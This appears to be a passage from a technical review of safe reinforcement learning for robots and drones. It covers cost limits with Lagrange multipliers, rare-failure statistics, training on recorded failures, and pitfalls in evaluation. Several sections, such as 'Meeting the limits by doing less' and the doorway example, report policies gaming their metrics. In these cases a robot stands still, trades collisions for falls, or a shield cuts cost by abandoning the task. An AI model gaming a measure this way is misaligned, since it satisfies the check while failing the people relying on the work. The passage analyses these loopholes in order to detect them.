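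Lim and Yoo also retested GradS using Yao and colleagues' released code. In the circle tasks with two limits, PPO with Lagrange multipliers did not reliably learn to follow the circle, with or without gradient shaping. Yao and colleagues had reported good results for this combination on the same three robots. The two papers used different training settings, and inventors may tune their own method better than competitors would. Whatever the reason, an engineer can't assume that the published results will carry over to a new robot.

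### Averages and rare failures

Suppose that 90 episodes have no collisions and the other 10 have a collision cost of 100 each. The average is 10, so the policy meets a limit of 10 despite those very bad episodes. The walking tests of LOCU used a stricter measure from SDAC:

$$\text{mean} + k \times \text{standard deviation}$$

The standard deviation in this example is 30. With $k$ at about 1.27, the lower of the two values in those tests, the measure is 48, so the policy fails.

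Engineers may instead want a limit that applies in every state. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that a single multiplier is unsuited to this because there are infinitely many states and each needs its own constraint. *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates limits on a single time step from limits on the whole episode, but even its single-step limits apply to an expected cost, so a policy could meet one and still occasionally fail at that step.

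Many methods discount costs as well as rewards, which can weaken a limit further. With a discount factor of 0.99, a pit entry at step 300 counts as only 0.05 of an entry. A limit of 0.01 on the discounted cost would therefore allow the robot to walk into the pit in about 20% of episodes. Evaluators should check the finished policy against undiscounted counts, as Tomilin and colleagues do in CRAX.

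Rare failures cause a different problem, because the algorithm estimates each cost from a limited number of episodes. Suppose the limit on pit entries is 0.01 per episode, the true rate is 0.02, and each update uses 100 episodes. In 13% of updates, the robot would never enter the pit, and the algorithm would lower the multiplier even though the true rate is twice the limit.

The multiplier also rises very slowly. With $\eta = 0.05$, the average increase is $0.05 \times (0.02 - 0.01)$, or 0.0005 per update, compared with 0.65 for collisions in the earlier example. If keeping the robot out of the pit requires a penalty of 10, the multiplier takes about 20,000 updates to reach it. Dividing each excess by its limit would raise the average increase to 0.05, but it would magnify the random variation by the same factor. Starting some episodes near the pit gives the algorithm more failures to learn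 from, but the engineers would then have to adjust the limit, since the robot would be near the pit more often than in normal use.

Some costs are hard to predict no matter how much data there is. *ECO* (2026), a study of humanoid walking, tried five constraints at once, and none of the algorithms it compared converged on the self-collision cost. *ECO* suggests that these collisions were not easy to predict from the information available to the algorithm in training.

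### More limits, more tuning

With one limit, Lagrangian methods can be fairly insensitive to their settings. In *ECO*, the energy cost settled near its limit of 60 J with each of three learning rates for the multiplier, the largest 100 times the smallest. Tomilin and colleagues also found that, in tasks with one limit each, costs stayed close to the limit across most settings of three safe training methods.

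PID settings can be harder to tune when there are several limits. Lim and Yoo tried 30 combinations of the three settings on the ball task with three limits, using GradS and five training runs per combination, or 150 runs in total. Only a narrow range of settings kept the costs fairly steady around their limits. If engineers chose among the same 30 combinations separately for each of three hazards, they would have 27,000 possibilities.

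Extra limits can also make the task impossible. The theory behind these methods usually assumes that some policy can satisfy every limit with some margin. There may be no such policy for a robot that must maintain a minimum speed on ice and almost never fall. At least one multiplier would then keep growing, and the penalties could far outweigh the reward. Engineers can check for this problem by training with one limit at a time and then adding the others, although failing to find a safe policy does not prove that none exists.

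### Meeting the limits by doing less

A robot can easily avoid collisions by standing still. In CRAX, PPO with a Lagrange multiplier stayed within the cost limit in 23 of 24 tasks, more than any other method, but it had the highest reward among the safe methods in only two. P3O was safe in 17 tasks and had the highest reward in eight. Someone who ranked the methods by safety alone would choose PPO with a Lagrange multiplier and might get a robot that achieves little.

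A limit on low speed, like the one Yao and colleagues used, prevents the robot from standing still, but the robot could still drive around without ever reaching a goal. When the task itself was made a constraint, CaT's success rate on the sideways stairs doubled, but the robot also spent more time over its torque limit. *Constraints as Rewards* (2025) builds the whole task from constraints, with no separate reward.

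Competing risks create another loophole, because the robot can bring its collision cost within the limit by falling more often. A separate limit on falls only partly prevents this. If the fall rate is 1% and the limit is 5%, falls could become five times as common during training without any penalty from the multiplier. Comparing collisions per 1,000 steps before and after training would show whether the robot had become better at avoiding obstacles.

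## Training on recorded failures of a given type

Separate multipliers change how much each failure counts in training. Engineers can also change how often the policy practises the situations in which it fails. If the walking robot keeps hitting the frame of one doorway, they can collect those episodes, put the robot back in front of the doorway and train it there. The full loop has five steps:

1. Run the policy, label each failure by hazard, and save the starting state, the layout of the room, the random seed and any disturbance.
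2. Choose one type of failure, taking into account how often it happens and how much harm it could do.
3. Recreate the conditions in which it happened.
4. Train the policy on a mixture of those episodes and ordinary ones.
5. Test the new policy on fresh cases, and count every type of failure as well as the chosen one.

In the third step, the engineers decide where each episode begins. Starting half a second before the collision gives the robot a lot of practice per hour of simulation, but it may already be moving too fast to stop. Starting on the far side of the room also lets the robot correct earlier mistakes, but it may fall on the way and get no practice at the doorway. In both cases, the current policy chooses its own actions instead of replaying the recorded ones. Engineers can also vary the width of the doorway or the approach angle so that the robot doesn't memorize a single escape.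 An adversarial search can supply more cases, but it doesn't show how often they occur in normal use.

The fourth step includes ordinary episodes to preserve what the policy already does well, because a robot that trains only at doorways may get worse at stairs.

### A failure memory for a drone

In *RefineFly*, Wang, Kang and colleagues (2026) built such a loop for a simulated drone that has to find an object from a written description and land near it. The drone's policy, AerialVLA, first learned by imitating expert flights. PPO then trained it further with a reward for landing within 20 m of the object and a different penalty for each of five types of failure. During this training, the software recorded 1,488 failures.

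| Failure | What counts | Penalty | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision | Physical contact, or an obstacle too close on the depth camera | 2.0 | 1,073 | 72.1% |
| Moving away | Distance to the object grows for 10 steps in a row | 1.5 | 183 | 12.3% |
| Timeout | 200 steps without success | 1.0 | 138 | 9.3% |
| Early stop | Landing outside the target area | 0.8 | 48 | 3.2% |
| Stuck | Almost no movement for 10 steps outside the target area | 1.2 | 46 | 3.1% |

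Collisions made up 72.1% of the failures during training, so they are the obvious type to start with, but this figure is not the finished policy's collision rate. Some flights also repeated tasks that the drone had already failed. The collision count includes near misses, because getting too close to an obstacle counts as a collision.

The failure memory is a list of tasks that the drone has failed. Each record holds the starting conditions, the scene, the type of failure, the status of the task and the number of failed retries. In one training flight in five, the current policy retries an unsolved task from the beginning. If the drone succeeds, the software marks the task as solved. After two failed retries, it drops the task so that tasks the drone is unlikely to solve don't use up the training time. The software adds new failures to the list as they happen.

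The software records the type of each failure, but the procedure that Wang and colleagues describe does not use it to choose the next task. The procedure selects unsolved tasks while keeping the scenes in set proportions. Collisions probably make up most of the replays simply because they make up most of the failures. To target collisions, an engineer would have to add a filter on the recorded type.

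At the end of the recorded period, 720 tasks were solved, 724 were still waiting and 44 had been dropped. A task counts as solved after one success, which is weak evidence of learning because the policy chooses its actions partly at random during training. A policy that had a 50% chance of success on every task and never improved would still solve half of its recorded failures at the first retry. The training budget allowed about 500 replays, so at least 220 of the 720 tasks must have been solved during ordinary flights.

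A better test compares two policies on the same tasks, one trained by PPO with the memory and one trained without it. In the table, a repaired task is one that only the policy with the memory completed, and a broken task is one that only the other policy completed.

| Test tasks | Number | Repaired | Broken | Success without memory | Success with memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar scenes | 1,418 | 304 | 190 | 48.2% | 56.2% |
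| New maps | 958 | 114 | 226 | 42.9% | 31.2% |
| New objects | 629 | 108 | 87 | 56.4% | 59.8% |
| All | 3,005 | 526 | 503 | 48.2% | 49.0% |

The overall success rate barely changed, but the two policies had different outcomes on a third of the tasks. The memory raised the success rate in familiar scenes and lowered it sharply on new maps. Both differences are far too large to be explained by the choice of test tasks. The gain on new objects could be explained that way, since a paired test gives a p-value of about 0.15.

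These results compare one policy of each kind, each tested with one random seed. Without a second plain PPO policy trained from another seed, it is impossible to tell how many of the 526 repairs and 503 breakages came from the memory.

Wang and colleagues suggest that repeated practice on particular tasks improved the policy in the places where it had practised but carried over poorly to others. They first added a penalty for drifting away from the original policy, which raised success on new maps from 31.2% to 37.5%. They then added a second stage of training that drew equally on all 19 scenes. Eight rare scenes went from 4% of the training tasks to 42%, and success rose to 44.9%. Over three evaluation seeds, however, this full version averaged 43.0% on new maps, almost the same as plain PPO scored with one seed. On new maps, the two changes may have only undone the damage from the memory.

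The comparison also leaves out the types of failure. In a repaired task, the drone may have stopped hitting buildings or stopped landing too early, and a broken task may have ended in a new collision. The published results therefore don't show whether the most common type of failure became rarer.

### Recreating the causes of a fall

Engineers can recreate the causes of failures instead of replaying individual episodes. For *SafeFall*, Meng, Liu and colleagues (2025) watched a Unitree G1 humanoid fall in the laboratory, identified six causes and reproduced each in simulation.

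| Cause | How the simulation recreates it |
|---|---|
| Sensor noise | 2 to 10 times as much noise as in the walking policy's training |
| External force | A sudden change in torso speed, up to 2 m/s forwards or backwards and 1 m/s sideways |
| Foot slip | A sudden 1 m/s sideways or lengthwise movement of the supporting foot |
| Foot trip | Unfamiliar ground and obstacles up to 15 cm high |
| Delay | Up to 200 ms between observation and action |
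| Wrong model of the robot | Joint stiffness and damping 0.2 to 3 times normal, and a centre of mass 10 cm out of place |

Real falls often have several causes, such as a slip during a control delay. Each of the 81,920 simulated trajectories therefore includes one to three such disturbances, in roughly the proportions seen on the real robot. The engineers introduced the disturbances, so they know which ones were present without judging a recording, but when there are three, they don't know which one made the robot fall.

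The trajectories served to train two programs. One is a small neural network that predicts falls from the robot's tilt, rotation and joint movements. For each trajectory, the first two thirds of the time before impact counted as safe and the last fraction of a second as falling. Meng and colleagues left out the stretch in between, because nobody can say exactly when a stumble becomes a fall. In one comparison, this omission cut false alarms from 0.35% to 0.06% of stable states and lengthened the average warning from 0.18 to 0.41 seconds. (The results table gives 0.41 seconds for a network that treated the last 0.2 seconds as falling, while the text attributes it to one that used 0.1 seconds.)

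The network checks the robot 50 times a second, so a false-alarm rate of 0.06% would mean a false alarm about every 33 seconds if the errors were independent. Each alarm takes control away from the walking policy. False alarms should be much rarer in normal walking, because the errors probably come in clusters and the test trajectories were full of disturbances. The network raised no false alarms when the experimenters gently pushed the real robot. The number of false alarms per hour of ordinary walking would be more useful to someone who wants to install the system.

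When the network predicts a fall, a second policy takes over. This policy was trained with reinforcement learning to land with as little damage as possible, with impacts on the head and hands weighted 1,000 times as heavily as those on the shins and shoulders. Like the soft-falling policy from Strauch and colleagues, it does not prevent falls, so the evaluation measures the damage from more than 5,000 simulated falls.

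| | Walking policy left running | Motors set to damp the movement | Protective policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average peak contact force | 4,036 N | 3,138 N | 1,279 N |
| Average peak joint torque | 613 N·m | 304 N·m | 132 N·m |
| Head or hand contact | 99% | 56% | 0.7% |

The paper's headline figure is a 68% reduction in contact force compared with the walking policy. Compared with simply damping the motors, the reduction is 59%. On the real robot, the protective policy lowered peak impulse (force added up over a tenth of a second) by 22% compared with damping.

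The test falls came from the same procedure as the training falls. The results combine all six causes, so readers can't tell whether the policy protects the robot as well in a trip as in a push, although Meng and colleagues had the labels to check this. They say the system works reliably only on flat or nearly flat ground, and that falls on stairs and ledges often do the most damage.

Failure records can go out of date when the walking controller changes. In a further test with a different controller, the protective policy still halved the peak contact force compared with damping, but the prediction network needed retraining because the robot moved differently before it fell. Engineers who retrain a walking policy may therefore have to collect its failures again.

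### A hazard suite that was not fit for training

Training on failures requires some idea of what the policy should have done. In reinforcement learning, the policy learns this by trial and error. FailBank, the method in *Learning from Runtime Feedback through Failure-Bank Self-Evolution for Vision-Language-Action Models* (Cui, Liu and colleagues, 2026), instead uses a safety program as a teacher. It makes supervised updates to robot-arm policies that learned by imitation, so it involves no reinforcement learning.

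The arm carries out a task under its own policy while the teacher, which knows the exact position of every object in the simulator, records the movement it would have made to stay clear of obstacles. The software then selects corrections that look useful and trains the policy to make them. It keeps corrections from failed episodes only if they came more than 30 steps before the arm entered the danger area, because later ones probably came too late.

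After training, the average success rate of $\pi_{0.5}$, the policy from Agarwal and Raghunathan's collision tests, rose from 66.0% to 74.5% across ten tasks. The cost of contacts the policy caused fell by 36%. All the training records came from one of the ten tasks, picking up a mango.

The teacher only watches during collection because its steering can cause failures. When Cui and colleagues let it steer the arm in 46 matched episodes, it prevented five failures but caused eight in episodes that would otherwise have succeeded. Those eight episodes supplied 2,400 of the 2,700 failure records, so a policy trained on the records would mostly have practised recovering from problems the teacher had caused.

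They also considered training on a separate suite of tasks in which the arm works near a stove or a candle. The suite adds a cost at every step when the gripper or an object is too close to the heat source. But in 42 to 50 of the 50 starting layouts for each task, the object the arm had to pick up was already too close. A teacher that pushes the arm away from the heat source would also keep it away from the object.

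Cui and colleagues tried a gentler teacher that withdrew the arm from the heat only after it had lifted the object. The success rate stayed at 48% on one task but fell from 48% to 8% on another. The cost also fell on the second task, because the arm was no longer completing it. They had decided beforehand that the teacher must pass on both tasks, so they did not train a policy on this suite.

The pilot tested the teacher's movements rather than a policy trained on them, which might have done better. The decision was still sensible, because the suite's cost function counts reaching for an object beside a stove as a failure, and a policy that learned to avoid every such failure would be useless. A better cost function might count only time near the stove that the task doesn't require, or only time in the part of the area closest to the flame.

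### Learning from a single failure signal

Labeling failures by type may be unnecessary if a policy can learn to avoid every kind of failure just from knowing that an episode ended in one. *Arrive and Survive* (Li, Duan and colleagues, 2026) makes this case with a method called Safe-CRL, whose only safety information is whether a failure has just ended the episode.

The method builds on contrastive reinforcement learning, in which a robot learns from its own recordings to reach goals. The algorithm takes a state and an action from a recording, picks a position the robot reached later, and treats it as the goal the action led to. It picks the position $h$ steps ahead with probability $(1-\gamma)\gamma^{h-1}$, so positions reached sooner are more likely to be picked. A scoring network learns to score these pairings of state and action with a goal higher than random pairings, and the policy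 learns to choose actions that score highly for the goal it is given.

A fall cuts the recording short. If only $L$ steps remain before it, their probabilities add up to

$$\hat Z = 1 - \gamma^{L},$$

which Li and colleagues call the survival mass. With $\gamma = 0.99$, it is 0.18 if the robot falls after 20 more steps and 0.99 if it keeps going for 500. The older method rescales both to 1. A lunge that takes the robot through the goal and onto its face can then look as good as a steady walk that ends in the same place.

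Safe-CRL puts the missing quantity back in two places. It multiplies each recording's contribution to the scoring network's training by $\hat Z$, so that short recordings count for less. It also trains a small network to predict the average survival mass $Z(s,a)$ for each state and action, and adds its logarithm to the score that the policy tries to maximise:

$$\text{corrected score} = f(s,a,g) + \ln Z(s,a)$$

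where $f$ is the original score for goal $g$. For the lunge, the correction is $\ln 0.18$, or about −1.7. For the steady walk it is close to zero. This second change does most of the work. On a task where a four-legged robot has to avoid pits, average survival was 381 steps with neither change, 411 with the first alone, 723 with the second alone and 788 with both.

Li and colleagues compared the two methods on 12 simulated tasks, after reducing the friction of the ground and weakening some of the humanoid's motors to make failures more common. Average survival was longer with Safe-CRL on all 12. On Humanoid Big Pitfall, where a humanoid has to reach a goal without falling or entering a pit, the humanoid spent an average of 474 of the 1,000 available steps at the goal with Safe-CRL, compared with 8 with the older method. The share of episodes in which the robot reached its goal at all was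 higher with Safe-CRL on seven tasks and lower on five.

These are large gains for a method that needs no hazard labels, no cost limits and no decision about which failure to work on first. Having no labels avoids disagreements between reviewers about how to label a failure. A new hazard also needs no new category, as long as it ends the episode.

But the signal on the pit tasks is the same for a fall and a pit entry, and survival time would rise if either became rarer. Better balance could explain much of the improvement. On Humanoid Goal, where only a fall counts as a failure, average survival rose from 114 to 413 steps in a test with smaller networks. A humanoid that stays upright longer has more time to walk into a pit, so pit entries could even have become more common.

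The single signal also treats all failures as equally bad, and it can't represent a minor failure such as touching a wall and walking on. Li and colleagues list the inability to handle costs that don't end the episode as a limitation of the method. Engineers who don't need such costs can still train with one bit and keep the hazard labels for the evaluation. The termination log already contains these labels, and the policy doesn't need them as input.

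### Checking whether the practice worked

Suppose the engineers have trained the walking robot on its doorway collisions and then run 1,000 fresh episodes with each version of the policy.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Reached the doorway | 800 | 400 |
| Hit the doorway | 80 | 40 |
| Fell before the doorway | 50 | 90 |
| Timed out before the doorway | 150 | 510 |
| Reached the goal | 720 | 360 |

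Doorway collisions have halved, but only because of competing risks. The robot has learned to stay back from the doorway and falls more often while doing so, so it reaches the doorway in fewer episodes. When it does get there, it still hits the frame in 10% of episodes.

A safety program can produce the same pattern without training. Cui and colleagues ran a shield called AEGIS on a task in which the arm must pick up an onion near some bottles. The benchmark's official cost fell from 16.33 to 0.27 per episode, and the success rate fell from 81.3% to 1.3%.

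Recorded failures make a poor test, even before anyone trains on them. If the old policy falls in 20% of episodes from any starting position, and engineers save 100 starting positions from which it fell, the same policy will fall about 20 times when they run it again from those positions. The drop from 100 falls to 20 looks like an improvement, although the policy has not changed. Engineers can avoid this error by rerunning the old policy on the same cases as the new one and comparing the results.

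Those cases are even worse after training, because the policy may have learned the individual doorways. Engineers should set aside some rooms before they start collecting failures. Setting aside random episodes is not enough if the same doorway appears in both groups. Cui and colleagues trained one version of their policy on 32 starting layouts of the mango task and tested it on 18 others, where success rose from 71.1% to 93.3%. The drop in cost on those 18 was too uncertain to count as an improvement. The failure memory gave the drone an eight-point gain in familiar scenes but a twelve-point loss on new maps, so testing only in familiar scenes would have hidden the loss.

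Training on one type of hazard may also fail to improve performance on a similar one. Cui and colleagues took the policy that had learned to avoid stationary obstacles and tested it on two tasks with moving obstacles. It did better than the original policy in 6 cases, worse in 3 and the same in 27, which is not evidence of a benefit.

Using a test set to choose settings can bias its results, even if engineers never train on it. Cui and colleagues found that success on a hard apple-picking task was 36% after 800 training steps and 54% after 2,400. They kept the 800-step version for their main results because they had found the better setting by looking at the evaluation tasks and would need new tasks to confirm it.

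Even a real improvement may not come from the chosen failures, since almost any extra training can change a policy. Cui and colleagues checked for this on the same apple task by training otherwise identical policies on altered records. Each figure is an average over three training runs.

| Training records | Success |
|---|---|
| No further training | 8.0% |
| Teacher's corrections removed | 19.3% |
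| Corrections of the same size in random directions | 20.0% |
| Teacher's real corrections | 34.2% |

The real corrections helped, but extra training without them accounts for 11 of the 26 percentage points gained. On an easier task with a lemon, the success rate was 94% with random corrections and 83% with real ones, in a single training run.

The drone's failure memory could support a similar test for one hazard. One group of policies would replay only collisions during training, and another would replay the same number of failures chosen without regard to type. Each group would include several training runs. The evaluators would then count all five kinds of failure on new maps and measure the distance flown. If collisions per kilometre fell further in the first group than in the second, the extra reduction would be due to choosing failures by type.
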